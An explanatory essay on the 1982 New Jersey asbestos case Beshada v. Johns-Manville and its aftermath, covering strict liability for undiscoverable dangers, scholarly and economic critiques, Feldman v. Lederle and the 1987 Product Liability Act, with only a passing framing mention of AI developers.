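# Beshada v. Johns-Manville: liability for unknowable risks and the argument about AI developers

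## What the New Jersey court decided in 1982

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered whether a company must pay for injuries from a danger that nobody could have discovered when it sold the product. The product was asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral fiber used in insulation, whose dust scars the lungs and causes cancer. The court held that the sellers could not escape liability by proving that the danger had been scientifically undiscoverable. Two years later, in a drug case, *Feldman v. Lederle*, it confined the ruling to its circumstances. The same question comes up again for developers of artificial intelligence, whose systems may do harm that nobody foresaw.

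### Negligence, strict liability and defects

Someone injured by a product can sue the maker for negligence or under strict liability. In negligence, the injured person (the plaintiff) has to prove that the company (the defendant) failed to take reasonable care. If a careful company would have done the same thing, the plaintiff loses. In strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Even under strict liability, a seller is not an insurer against all harm from its product, as the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, said in an early asbestos case, *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973).

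So a great deal hangs on the word "defective". Courts sort defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands.
- A design defect lies in the plan itself, so every unit has it. A New Jersey Courts model jury instruction lets a plaintiff prove one by showing that the product's dangers outweigh its usefulness, so that a reasonably careful maker would not have sold it in that form.
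- A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning on a product that may be perfectly made and perfectly designed. The claim that goes with it is called failure to warn, and *Beshada* concerned nothing else.

A cracked bottle is defective whether or not its maker knew about the crack. It is harder to disregard what the maker knew when the alleged defect is a missing warning, because a label can only describe a danger that somebody has noticed. Can a product be defective because it lacks a warning that nobody could have written? Companies sued over such a warning raise the state-of-the-art defense, arguing that the science available at the time of sale could not have revealed the danger.

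### The suits and the motion

*Beshada* combined six lawsuits on behalf of 59 workers, some of whom had died. Eighteen had worked for Jersey Central Power and Light, twenty-one were pipefitters at Hercules, Inc., and eighteen had worked for Research Cottrell. The widows of two other men, Earl Beckwith and James Crilley, brought the remaining suits. The plaintiffs alleged asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen.

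Some of the exposure went back to the 1930s. The suits came so late because asbestos diseases develop slowly. The fibers stay in the lung and keep damaging tissue for decades, and according to the Fifth Circuit, asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. The plaintiffs said the products carried no warning before the 1960s. The companies answered that no one had known, or could have known, of the danger.

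In September 1981 plaintiffs' lawyers asked the trial judge to strike that defense, which would bar the companies from raising it. The judge refused, reading earlier cases to mean that the law presumed a maker knew of its product's dangers unless the maker proved they were unknowable. The intermediate appeals court declined to hear an appeal. The New Jersey Supreme Court took the case and struck the defense, six votes to none, before any trial.

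The court ruled before a jury had weighed any evidence, so it took the companies' version of the facts as true for the sake of argument. Justice Pashman, who wrote the opinion, noted a "substantial factual dispute about what defendants knew and when they knew it" and declined to resolve it. The court held that the companies would lose this defense even if the danger of asbestos had been unknowable, but it never found that the danger had been unknowable.

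### From assumed knowledge to unknowable risk

The court's reasoning starts from a 1973 proposal by John Wade, a law dean, who wanted a practical way to apply strict liability without guessing at what a company had in mind. Under his test, a court assumes that the defendant knew of the product's dangerous condition, then asks whether it was negligent to sell the product as it was with that knowledge. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge, and it applies regardless of what the company actually knew.

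The New Jersey Supreme Court adopted the test in *Cepeda v. Cumberland Engineering Company, Inc.* (1978). An eighteen-year-old factory worker had lost four fingers in a machine that cut plastic strands into pellets. The machine came with a guard, but workers had to remove it to clear jams, and someone had left it off. The plaintiff's expert testified that an interlock, a device that stops the machine when the guard is off, would have cost $25 or $30, and that engineers had known of interlocks since the turn of the century. It was reasonable to assume that this maker knew of the danger. The court also quoted a formula from another dean, Page Keeton, that measures a product's danger by what science can show at the time of trial. Nobody in *Cepeda* had a reason to argue over the difference between what was known at the time of trial and what was known at the time of sale.

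Three years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court extended the test to warnings in *Freund v. Cellofilm Properties, Inc.* (1981). Elmer Freund was severely burned when dust of nitrocellulose, a very flammable chemical, caught fire at a paint plant. The trial judge instructed the jury in the language of negligence, and the jury found for the manufacturer. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge should have told the jury that the law imputes knowledge of the danger to the manufacturer. But this manufacturer had admitted that it knew of the danger. It had printed a fire warning on the drums, and the parties disputed whether that warning was adequate. *Freund* therefore established imputed knowledge in warning cases without deciding how far that rule extended.

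The asbestos companies argued that *Freund* imputed only the knowledge that existed when they made the product. They also relied on New Jersey's definition of a safe product, which required that its usefulness outweigh its risk and that its maker had reduced the risk as far as possible without spoiling the usefulness. The court's example was a car without seatbelts, which does more good than harm but is still defective because belts would make it safer without making it less useful. A warning also makes a product safer without making it less useful. But the companies argued that nobody could have warned of a danger unknown to science, so no further reduction of the risk had been possible.

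The justices replied that this was an excuse for the companies' conduct, which is relevant to negligence, not strict liability. The product was unsafe without a warning, whatever the reason it lacked one. They conceded that the phrase "duty to warn" is misleading here, since it sounds like an order to do the impossible. In their view, strict liability contains no such order and only determines who pays when an unsafe product has hurt someone.

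They borrowed a further argument from Keeton. Even on the companies' reading, a seller would be liable for a danger that some genius could have found, though no ordinary careful company would have. They argued that the seller should not escape liability when the danger was just as great and not even a genius could have found it, since the two situations look much the same from the seller's side. The court also gave policy reasons, which were to spread losses, encourage safety research and simplify trials.

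In a footnote, the court calls imputed knowledge a legal fiction and denies that it implies the companies knew, or could have known, about the danger. But in a warning case, imputing that knowledge nearly settles whether the product was defective. Under the second half of Wade's test, the seller must have acted reasonably given what it is presumed to know. Labels cost almost nothing to print, so hardly any company that knew its dust could kill would be acting reasonably if it sold the product unlabeled. The plaintiff must still prove exposure, illness and the causal link between them.

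In footnote 6, the court left open whether the state-of-the-art defense survives in cases about safety devices, such as a missing guard or interlock. It saw strong similarities with warning cases and said only that there might be distinctions. One obvious possible distinction is that a safer design can add significant cost or make the product less useful.

### Four states of a risk

The ruling's effect depends on how well hidden the danger was. Lung cancer, which asbestos also causes, is a good example. Suppose a company sells asbestos insulation without a warning, and a worker develops lung cancer from it many years later.

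If the company had studies of the cancer in its own files, it knew of the risk and would be liable under any rule.

Sometimes other people know of a danger and the company selling the product does not. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a medical review, recounts that German and Austrian papers reported a link between asbestos and lung cancer in 1938 and that the German government made the disease compensable in 1943. An American seller in 1944 might have read none of this. In negligence, it is liable only if a reasonable company would have learned of the research. The Fifth Circuit in *Borel* held makers to the knowledge of an expert who keeps up with the science, but even that demanding standard might not cover wartime German publications. Under strict liability as the New Jersey companies described it, the seller is liable even if its ignorance was excusable, because the danger was knowable.

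Or suppose nobody had linked asbestos to lung cancer, but the means of doing so existed. The British study that established the link in 1955 followed 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years where they were likely to breathe asbestos, and compared their deaths with the rates for men in general. Eleven had died of lung cancer, when 0.8 deaths would have been expected. Such a comparison needs work records, death records and arithmetic. If it was feasible in, say, 1935, the link could have been discovered that year. A negligence claim would succeed only if a reasonable company would have done the study. Under strict liability, the seller would be liable even with the defense available, because the New Jersey Supreme Court counted a danger as "knowable" if a scientist could have found it with the research methods and tests of the day.

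In the final hypothetical case, the sale takes place in the first years of the industry, before anyone had breathed the dust long enough for a tumor to appear, and no laboratory test could have revealed the risk sooner. Because the risk was undiscoverable at the time of the sale, the company is liable only under *Beshada*.

| The risk at the time of sale | Negligence | Strict liability with the state-of-the-art defense | *Beshada* |
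|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the seller | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Unknown to the seller, known to others | Pays if a reasonable company would have learned of it | Pays | Pays |
| Undiscovered, but discoverable with existing tests | Pays if a reasonable company would have run the tests | Pays | Pays |
| Undiscoverable | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays |

The middle column follows the defense as the companies argued it in New Jersey. The columns differed less in Texas, where the Fifth Circuit limited the duty to warn to reasonably foreseeable dangers and said that this coincided with the standard of care in negligence.

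Real risks also move between these states gradually. *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, a lecture on the causes of cancer, traces the American and British research on asbestos and lung cancer. In 1935 two doctors, Lynch and Smith, reported a single tumor in a man with asbestosis, and few people took notice. In 1949 Merewether found lung cancer in 13.2 percent of autopsies on people with asbestosis, compared with 1.3 percent for silicosis, a similar dust disease. Proof came in 1955. A jury asked when the danger became "known" could defend any of those dates.

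### What the asbestos makers knew

The companies said that, until the 1960s, American doctors thought the danger was confined to textile mills, where the dust was far thicker than in a shipyard. Their one substantial piece of support was a 1945 study in which Fleischer, Drinker and colleagues examined insulation workers in Navy shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95 percent of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty years to become diagnosable. The researchers also cautioned that steady work in heavy dust would have produced considerably more disease.

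The rest of the medical record is hard to reconcile with the companies' account. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, a history of asbestos regulation, dates the first published X-ray evidence to 1918 and reports that American and Canadian insurers began refusing to insure asbestos workers soon afterwards. According to the evidence the Fifth Circuit summarized in *Borel*, specialists universally accepted by the mid-1930s that the dust caused asbestosis, and doctors had reported cases among insulation workers as early as 1934. When Selikoff and colleagues examined 1,522 members of an insulators' union for a 1965 study, they found signs of asbestosis in almost half, and abnormalities in more than 90 percent of those with over forty years in the trade. No manufacturer had ever tested its products' effects on the people who installed them. At the very least, it seems the manufacturers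 could have discovered decades earlier that insulation workers were at risk of asbestosis.

The New Jersey justices pointed to a stronger statement in the Eastern District of Texas' *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp.* (1981), where the trial judge had written that one could fairly say the industry knew of the danger by the mid-1930s. The statement carries less weight than it seems to, because it was background in a pretrial order and rested on a 1935 article about asbestos workers' lungs, and the judge had held no trial on the point. The order barred the companies from presenting state-of-the-art evidence, on the theory that *Borel* had already settled the matter. Nineteen days after *Beshada*, the Fifth Circuit's *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation* (1982) reversed the order. The appeals judges reasoned that nobody could tell whether the *Borel* jury had dated the duty to warn from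 the 1930s or the 1960s, and defendants had won about half of the roughly 70 similar trials held by then. The reversal left juries to decide what the makers had known.

Company papers are more damaging than the *Hardy* line. A 1978 news report that Common Dreams (2024) reposted describes letters from the 1930s and 1940s between the president of Raybestos-Manhattan and a Johns-Manville attorney, Vandiver Brown. A judge who reviewed the papers saw "a conscious effort by the industry in the 1930s to downplay" the information for fear of lawsuits. ToxicDocs (1948), an online archive of industry papers, has published a confidential letter in which an executive at another asbestos company thanks Brown for a laboratory report on asbestos dust and for his comments on it. Raybestos-Manhattan and Johns-Manville were both defendants in *Beshada*, but so were other manufacturers and some distributors,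 and letters between two firms are weak evidence of what the rest knew.

Even so, juries did not always blame the makers. *Schachtman Law's Tort Law's Sleight of Hand*, a lawyer's attack on the ruling, describes two later New Jersey cases in which the plaintiffs gave up the benefit of *Beshada* and sued in negligence. Both juries found for the defense. Two verdicts reported by a critic of the rule prove little about what the industry knew, but together with the even split that the Fifth Circuit counted, they suggest that the New Jersey plaintiffs benefited when the court took that question away from the jury.

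## The court's reasons and the objections to them

The New Jersey justices thought their earlier cases supported striking the defense. But the most important question, they said, was whether making sellers pay for undiscoverable dangers would serve the purposes of strict liability. They gave four reasons for thinking it would: sellers can spread the cost of injuries through their prices, they will do more safety research if they have to pay for what they miss, trials will be simpler, and it is unfair to leave the loss with the victim.

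Lawyers attacked the ruling within months. A comment in the Georgetown Law Journal was titled "Requiring Omniscience". Lawyers from both sides of the case continued the debate in the Fordham Law Review. Placitella and Darnell (1983), who had represented the workers, defended the decision. Andrew Berry (1984), who had argued for the manufacturer Owens-Illinois, asked in his title whether it was a revolution or an aberration. *Generic Product Risks* (Page, 1983) is probably the most useful examination from those years. Page, a law professor at Georgetown, wanted manufacturers to pay for unknowable dangers but thought most of the court's reasons were weak.

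John Wade, the dean whose test the court had applied, was one of the critics. He wrote in 1983 that he had meant the test to cover only manufacturing flaws, never unknowable hazards. Wade would assume that the maker had the knowledge available at the time of sale. *The Function of State of the Art Evidence in Strict Products Liability* (1984), a case comment, points out that Page Keeton, the other dean on whom the court relied, would assume that the maker had the knowledge available by the time of trial. Terry (1991), in *State of the Art Evidence*, described imputed knowledge as a conclusive presumption, one that no evidence can rebut. On Wade's account, proof that the danger was unknowable would rebut it, and the *Beshada* trial judge had read the New Jersey cases the same way. The justices had taken the two deans to agree, as had most readers before 1983. Still, they had lost one of their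 two main authorities, so their decision depended more on the policy reasons.

### Spreading the cost

On cost, the court reasoned that a product's price should cover all its costs, including the injuries it causes, and that a seller is better placed than an injured worker to insure against those injuries and can add the premium to the price. It concluded that the seller should pay, so that the cost falls on the companies that profit from the product and the customers who use it.

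The companies objected that nobody can put a price on a hazard that nobody has predicted. The cost would end up with the public at large, through a general rise in insurance premiums. The New Jersey Supreme Court admitted "some truth in this assertion" and gave three replies:

- The same is true of a danger that scientists could have found but this particular company missed, and sellers already have to pay for those.
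- It is better to spread the cost over everyone who makes, sells and buys products than to leave it with the people who fall ill.
- Prices will come to include the cost of insuring against the possibility that a product turns out to be defective.

The last reply works only if an insurer can set a premium. Insurers can cover manufacturing defects because they occur in a small and fairly predictable share of units. They can also estimate the number of car accidents, or of bad reactions to a drug whose side effects are known. Page observed that insurers cannot even guess at the risk from an undiscoverable danger. If the danger is inherent in the product, it also threatens every user at once. He cites an estimate that nine million American workers were exposed to asbestos in the 1940s and 1950s.

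Courts disagreed about which insurers owed the money. Some divided the cost among all the companies that had insured the maker while the worker was breathing the dust, and another made whichever insurer covered the maker when the disease appeared pay. *The Long-Tail Liability Revolution*, a study of claims for harm that appears many years after the conduct that caused it, ranks the rise of such claims among the very few developments that have transformed insurance law. Page did not think any of this should excuse the makers, because it would be perverse if a company became less likely to pay the more harm it might do.

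James Henderson, another law professor, objected that by the time anyone discovers the danger, the maker has already sold the dangerous goods at the old price. It then withdraws the product or adds a warning, and recovers the damages by charging more for its other products, which may be safe. Page doubted that a company could raise those prices in a competitive market, since a rival with no such debts would undercut it. The money would have to come out of profits or loans.

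Separating past sales from future ones, as Page did, resolves much of this dispute. Makers who know the rule in advance can try to insure against unforeseen risks and include the premium in their prices. But the price of insulation sold in 1940 included no such premium, and a ruling in 1982 came too late to add one. Page faulted the court for not considering whether the new rule should apply only to the future. He conceded that such a limit would be hard to apply to workers exposed for decades, and it would have done little for most of the plaintiffs in *Beshada*.

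A more basic objection is that almost any manufacturer can spread losses better than almost any victim, including losses from sharp knives and fast cars. If this were a sufficient reason to make the seller pay, sellers would have to pay for every injury their products cause, which the court did not want. The argument about cost therefore has to be combined with another argument that applies specifically to unknowable dangers.

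### Rewarding safety research

The second argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What scientists can discover at a given date depends partly on how much industry has spent on looking.
2. Companies will spend more on looking if they have to pay for the dangers they miss.
3. So making them pay will bring dangers to light sooner.

The companies answered that research cannot find a danger that is undiscoverable by definition. The justices thought the companies were treating the state of scientific knowledge as fixed, when their own research spending had helped determine it.

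Economists have since examined the same question. Ben-Shahar (2000), in *Causation and Forseeability*, a survey of the field, starts from Guido Calabresi's 1975 point that the threat of liability cannot deter someone who puts the probability of the harm at zero. Although this seems to favor the companies, a company may know that its line of business tends to cause unexpected harm without knowing what the harm will be. Ben-Shahar's example is handing a loaded gun to a child, which can go wrong in many ways that nobody would think to list. How much a company knows also depends on what it stands to lose by not knowing. Ben-Shahar would therefore excuse only the risks that are too expensive to anticipate.

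Suppose a product has a 10 percent chance of causing $100 million of harm, an expected harm of $10 million. For $2 million, the maker can do research that, if the danger exists, has a 50 percent chance of revealing it early enough to prevent the harm. The research reduces expected harm by $5 million, so it is worth doing. Whether the maker does it depends on the liability rule and on the maker's assets.

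| The maker's position | Expected liability without research | Expected liability with research | Saving | Does the $2 million research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liable for all harm | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Excused for every danger it has not discovered | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| State-of-the-art defense, courts make no mistakes | $5 million | $0 | $5 million | Yes |
| State-of-the-art defense, victims can prove one discoverable danger in three | $1.7 million | $0 | $1.7 million | No |
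| Liable for all harm, but with assets of only $20 million | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | No |

The first two rows make the court's case look easier than it is, because the defense that the court struck excused only ignorance of dangers that nobody could have found with the methods of the day. If courts applied that defense perfectly, a maker that skipped the research would still pay for the discoverable half of the harm. Doing the research would save it $5 million, the same amount it would save a maker that is liable for everything. Striking the defense would then add nothing to the incentive to do research. It would only move the cost of the undiscoverable half of the harm, another $5 million, from the victims to the maker.

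So the court's argument needs another premise. One possibility, which the court did raise, is that a whole industry neglected research for so long that a danger was still undiscoverable when the product was sold. The other is that victims often fail to prove what a company could have found. Page made a similar point about negligence. Proof is difficult, injured people accept poor settlements because they need the money, and lawyers who work for a share of the damages turn down doubtful cases. Makers who expect this will spend too little on safety, and a stricter rule pushes them back towards the right amount.

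Shavell (1992) analyzed this question formally in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarize his result: strict liability leads a company to gather as much information as is best for society. Under negligence, the outcome depends on details such as whether courts look at the company's decision to investigate or only at the precautions it took. Bajtelsmit and Thistle add insurance, which weakens the incentive to investigate. An insured company can stay ignorant and pay a premium based on the average risk, whereas investigating might reveal a higher risk and raise its premium. Insurers who raise premiums after a bad year restore some of the incentive. Even so, the court's first two reasons are in tension, because the better insurance spreads the loss, the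 less a company loses by not investigating.

In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, the company knows the odds that its activity is dangerous but not whether it is. With an unknowable risk, the company may not know even the odds. Suppose that research on the product in the example could find nothing. The expected liability stays at $10 million whatever the maker does, which adds $10 to the cost of each unit if it plans to sell a million. The maker raises its price, buys insurance if it can, and sells fewer units, so fewer people are exposed. Ben-Shahar explains that liability for unpreventable harm affects how much of an activity a company undertakes but does not make the company too careful, because extra care would not reduce its liability. But a maker that never suspects something could go wrong charges nothing extra and sells as much as before.

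Henderson argued that a company has a reason not to test products already on the market if it must pay for whatever anyone later discovers. Page replied that harm usually comes to light anyway, and that a company gains by finding it first, because it can recall the product or add a warning before more people are hurt. He also pointed to federal laws that require makers of cars and consumer goods to report serious hazards. A later economic paper, Ben-Shahar (2005), gives Henderson some support, arguing that the law does weaken makers' incentives to learn about the risks of products already in use. Page's reply fits asbestos poorly, because the diseases took decades to appear and a company that avoided looking for them could keep selling for a long time.

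Page also argued that if liability encourages companies to discover dangers, it should encourage them to invent safety devices too. Yet courts widely agree that a maker that has not been negligent is not liable for failing to use safety technology that was unavailable when it made the product. Page found it hard to see why liability would speed up one kind of research and not the other. The New Jersey justices had left the question of safety devices open, so they did not have to explain the difference.

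### Sparing juries the question

The justices doubted that juries could understand, let alone answer, the question of what scientists could have known. Each side would have to hire experts in the history of science to speculate about what was feasible in a given year. Because scientific knowledge depends partly on research spending, a jury would first have to decide whether the industry had spent enough on safety in, say, the 1930s. If it had not, the experts would have to testify about what scientists would have known by 1945 with proper funding. The justices also feared that jurors would start asking whether the company was to blame for its ignorance, which is a negligence question. They concluded that it was better to exclude the issue from trials altogether.

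One objection is that courts regularly answer questions like this. In a negligence case over a car's design, a jury has to decide what a reasonable engineer would have done years earlier, and Page noted that courts had not stopped hearing such cases. Dropping the requirement to prove carelessness would make design trials cheaper too, but few people consider that a sufficient reason to drop it. Page accepted that guessing what science could have found is more speculative than judging whether a known danger could have been designed out, so he gave the court's argument some weight. Contrary to the court, the 1984 case comment concluded that the defense helps resolve product claims efficiently.

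The ruling may not have saved much trial time. Plaintiffs still had to prove that asbestos had caused their illness, often decades after they had breathed it. Those who wanted punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company, also had to show what it had known. Schachtman Law describes one of the New Jersey cases in which the plaintiff gave up the benefit of *Beshada*. The plaintiff's lawyers wanted punitive damages, so they were going to present the detailed history regardless. The manufacturer objected to facing that evidence while the ruling barred it from arguing that the danger had been unknowable, and the plaintiff agreed to sue in negligence instead.

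The argument is more persuasive when combined with the one about research. In the example above, the defense did not weaken the incentive to do research as long as courts applied it correctly, but the incentive failed once victims could prove only one discoverable danger in three. If the justices were right about juries, the third and fourth rows of the table show the difference between the defense in theory and in practice. But the justices offered no evidence about how often juries made mistakes.

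### The victim and the seller

The court's last reason is fairness. Without a warning, the workers did not know about the hazard and could not protect themselves. The sellers had profited from the product, and society at large had benefited from it. The court therefore concluded that the sellers and the public that buys their goods should bear the unforeseen costs, not "the innocent victim" alone.

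On the facts the court assumed, however, the seller was innocent too. The case comment quotes a book on traffic accidents, which argues that a court needs some reason for an award beyond the victim's need for compensation, because otherwise it is only moving a loss from one person to another and paying lawyers to do it. The seller's profit is a better reason than need, but it has the same problem as the argument about cost, since sellers profit from knives too. It is also unfair to change the rules afterwards. Keeton first suggested in 1961 that products be judged by later knowledge, so Page thought makers had arguably been on notice from then on. But the exposures in *Beshada* went back to the 1930s.

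Page thought his argument from fairness was better. A company that sells a product implies that it is safe for ordinary use, and people rely on that when they decide what to buy and how to handle it. If the product turns out to have a danger that nobody knew about, its users get "an unpleasant surprise", having had no chance to decide whether to run the risk or to insure themselves against it. On this view, liability depends on what the user knew, whatever the maker could have known. The maker is therefore liable for an undiscoverable danger, just as it is for a crack in a bottle that no amount of care would have caught.

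Unlike the court's version, this argument separates unknowable dangers from the rest. Smokers in 1983 knew that smoking causes cancer, and cooks know that knives cut, so neither can complain of a surprise. One could object that people who use a new material should expect some surprises. Page answered a similar point about manufacturing defects by saying that a vague sense that something might be wrong is practically useless, because nobody can act on it.

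Page's argument is weakest for people who never used the product. He gives the example of someone killed at home in bed by a crashing airplane. That person had no expectations about the airplane, and Page accepted that his argument would not help the family. He thought hidden dangers of this kind would rarely hurt anyone but users. But one of his footnotes mentions seven wives of asbestos workers who had regularly brushed their husbands' work clothes and died of mesothelioma. The court's cruder argument, that the seller profited and the victim did nothing wrong, easily covers them.

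### When the maker cannot pay

All four reasons depend on the company being able to pay. On August 26, 1982, seven weeks after the decision, Manville Corporation filed for bankruptcy reorganization, in which a company keeps operating while a court works out what its creditors will get. Manville was the parent of the Johns-Manville companies in the case and the largest asbestos producer in the western world. It gave the projected cost of asbestos lawsuits as the main reason for filing.

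The New Jersey ruling should not be blamed for Manville's bankruptcy filing, despite the suggestive timing. Manville faced claims all over the country, most of them under other states' laws, and said it could not pay the total. The filing was based on a forecast, so it does not prove that the company had run out of money. It does show that even when a rule makes the seller liable for everything, victims may still have to wait for payment alongside banks and suppliers.

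Insolvency also undermines the argument about research. In the last row of the table, the maker is liable for all the harm but can lose no more than its $20 million. Research that halves the risk is worth only $1 million to the maker, so it does not spend the $2 million the research would cost. With these numbers, any maker with less than $40 million would make the same choice. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof", and Ben-Shahar lists this problem among the reasons safety regulation may do better than lawsuits at preventing mass injuries.

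One proposal in his survey is to make companies pay for a risk when they create it, before anyone falls ill. Each person exposed would collect their expected loss while the company still had the money. That might have worked for asbestos once doctors understood the disease. It cannot work for an unknowable risk, because nobody can calculate the expected loss from an undiscovered danger.

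## How later courts and legislatures limited the rule

The New Jersey Supreme Court soon declined to extend *Beshada* beyond the asbestos industry in a case about an antibiotic that had turned a child's teeth gray. Most American courts and legislatures that have since considered the rule have also declined to adopt it.

### The antibiotic case

Carol Ann Feldman, the plaintiff in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), was born in February 1960. Her father, a pharmacist and doctor, gave her Declomycin roughly seven or more times between the autumn of 1960 and the end of 1963 to prevent secondary infections when she was ill. The drug is a tetracycline, one of a family of antibiotics first sold in 1948. A representative of its maker, Lederle Laboratories, had given him samples. Her baby teeth were gray-brown and her permanent teeth a deeper gray. She sued Lederle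 for failing to warn doctors that the drug could discolor teeth.

Experts for both sides agreed that scientific papers had connected tetracycline with stained teeth by 1960, but disagreed about what the papers showed. In 1956 a researcher reported that the drug built up in the growing bones and teeth of mice. A 1959 article described 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses, and 40 of them had dark stains on their teeth. Feldman's expert thought Lederle should have started investigating in 1956. Lederle's expert replied that the human evidence before 1962 came only from very sick children on massive doses. Declomycin went on sale in 1959, and permanent teeth developing that year would take another two and a half years to come through.

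On November 16, 1962, Lederle wrote to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposing that all its tetracyclines carry a warning that use in early childhood may discolor the teeth. The FDA agreed to a similar warning in February 1963 but then left out Declomycin because it saw practically no clinical evidence about that drug. Eight doctors complained to Lederle about Declomycin that year. The company added the warning in mid-December, about when the child stopped taking the drug.

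A jury found for Lederle, but the Supreme Court unanimously ordered a new trial. The trial judge had upheld the verdict based on what Lederle knew or should have known in 1960, when the treatment began. The justices found overwhelming evidence that Lederle knew enough to warn doctors by mid-November 1962, yet it kept selling the drug without a warning. It would have to pay at least for any staining added by doses after that date. The justices also found that the FDA's rules had not stopped Lederle from adding a warning on its own.

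### What a maker should have known

For the doses before November 1962, the new jury needed a rule about dangers that Lederle had not yet recognized. The court held that a maker must warn of dangers it knew about or should have known about, given the information reasonably available or obtainable when it sold the product. Lawyers call what a maker should have known its "constructive knowledge." Justice Schreiber, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that users learn nothing from being told that a product might have some danger nobody can identify. He denied that the court's earlier cases had treated makers as if they knew about unknowable dangers. John Wade understood his own test the same way.

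The standard is still demanding. As in *Borel*, the law treats a maker as having an expert's knowledge, and the maker may also have to run tests. Complaints from a substantial number of doctors or consumers can require a warning, and a maker cannot wait for definitive proof that its product caused the harm. If it learns, or should have learned, of a danger after the sale, it may have to take reasonable steps to tell the people who already have the product. Lederle would have had to alert the doctors it had supplied, including the child's father.

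The court also shifted the burden of proof to the maker, because the maker is the expert, often tests the product itself and sells it for profit. In negligence, the plaintiff has to show that the maker should have known of the danger, but after *Feldman* the maker has to show that the information was not reasonably available. The justices admitted that negligence and strict liability are otherwise "functional equivalents" in warning cases, so the burden of proof is the main remaining difference.

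The surviving part of the rule matters for the argument about research, which was strongest where victims could seldom prove that a danger had been discoverable. If the maker must prove that a danger was undiscoverable, it pays damages in the doubtful cases and so regains its incentive to do research. But each trial then requires the historical experts whom *Beshada* was supposed to make unnecessary.

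The court restricted *Beshada* "to the circumstances giving rise to its holding" rather than overruling it, but did not say what those circumstances were. It hinted at two differences between the cases. *Feldman* concerned drugs "vital to health", and the asbestos makers might have been alerted early on by information outside the scientific literature, in which case the danger in *Beshada* may not have been unknowable.

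### A rule for asbestos alone

Within a month, Owens-Illinois, an asbestos manufacturer, tested the restriction by asking a New Jersey trial judge to let it present state-of-the-art evidence. Judge Keefe refused. He interpreted the "circumstances" of *Beshada* as a vast number of people injured by one product, after a delay so long that neither side could sensibly litigate what was known and when. In December 1984 the state Supreme Court affirmed his order in a single sentence, saying that *Beshada* applied to all pending asbestos cases.

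The manufacturers then argued in federal court that New Jersey was violating the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by denying them a defense that it allowed other companies. In matters of economic policy, a state needs only a rational basis for treating groups differently. In 1986 a majority of the judges of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey found that the state had one. Asbestos trials combined many workers, many manufacturers and exposures decades old, and a jury would have to decide what each company could have known on a series of remote dates. The judges conceded that any of these difficulties could arise with another product, but in asbestos cases they all arose at once.

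In *In Re Asbestos Litigation* (1987), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, affirmed but called the basis for the rule "adequate, albeit minimal". The judges noted that the manufacturers could still ask the legislature for help, but a 1984 bill to overturn *Beshada* had died in committee. The judges were most skeptical of the argument that the rule would simplify trials. In *Fischer v. Johns-Manville Corp.* (1986), the New Jersey Supreme Court had let asbestos victims seek punitive damages, which brought evidence about what companies knew back into the same trials.

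One of the three appeals judges offered a firmer justification. In *Fischer*, the state court had described eleven scientific articles from 1936 to 1941 on the danger to the lungs, compensation claims by workers as early as 1933, and a company doctor who regularly saw asbestosis from 1944 on. The judge took this to mean that the New Jersey justices had by then decided, as a general fact about the industry, that the danger was knowable at all relevant times. In his view, denying the defense merely stopped companies from disputing that fact in thousands of trials.

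This makes *Beshada* much easier to defend, but it removes what was distinctive about the case, since the makers would now be liable for a knowable danger. His version also has a weakness, since the Fifth Circuit had refused to treat the history of asbestos as settled when juries kept disagreeing about it. And knowledge of asbestosis in the 1930s does not show that every later disease from every asbestos product was discoverable then.

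In 1994, the New Jersey Supreme Court considered differences between asbestos products in the case of Albert Becker, a mechanic who worked on asbestos brakes and clutches from 1953 to 1985 and died of mesothelioma. The trial judge had told the jury that any asbestos product sold without a warning was defective, and the jury had awarded a total of $1 million. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Experts had disagreed about whether processed chrysotile, the type of asbestos in brake linings, causes mesothelioma in people who handle it. The court explained that *Beshada* had only removed a defense and that a jury still had to decide whether the particular product was dangerous.

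### New Jersey's 1987 statute

In 1987 the New Jersey legislature passed a Product Liability Act, which applies to suits filed after July 22 of that year. Under the section headed *No liability if warning provided*, a maker is not liable for failure to warn if the product carries an adequate warning. If the maker "discovers or reasonably should discover" a danger after the product has left its control, it avoids liability by providing an adequate warning then. An adequate warning is one that a "reasonably prudent person" would have given in the same or similar circumstances and that tells users enough about the danger and safe use. This standard is close to *Feldman*, because no prudent person could have warned of an undiscoverable danger.

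The legislature gave makers more protection against design claims. The neighboring section of the New Jersey Statutes, *Exemptions from liability*, protects a maker if no practical and technically feasible alternative design existed when the product left the maker's control. The American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns to limit such lawsuits, lists an exception, subject to further conditions, for egregiously unsafe products whose dangers users could not be expected to know. *After The Sale*, an article by the law firm Riker Danzig, notes that conforming to the state of the art on the day of sale is an absolute defense to a design claim but not to a warning claim. A maker that could not have warned on that day may still have to warn later.

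*Feldman*'s rule that a maker must prove its claim that a danger was unknowable probably survived as well. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, explains that the person suing must prove that the product was not reasonably safe, but the Act also has a section headed "Burden of proof rules unaltered".

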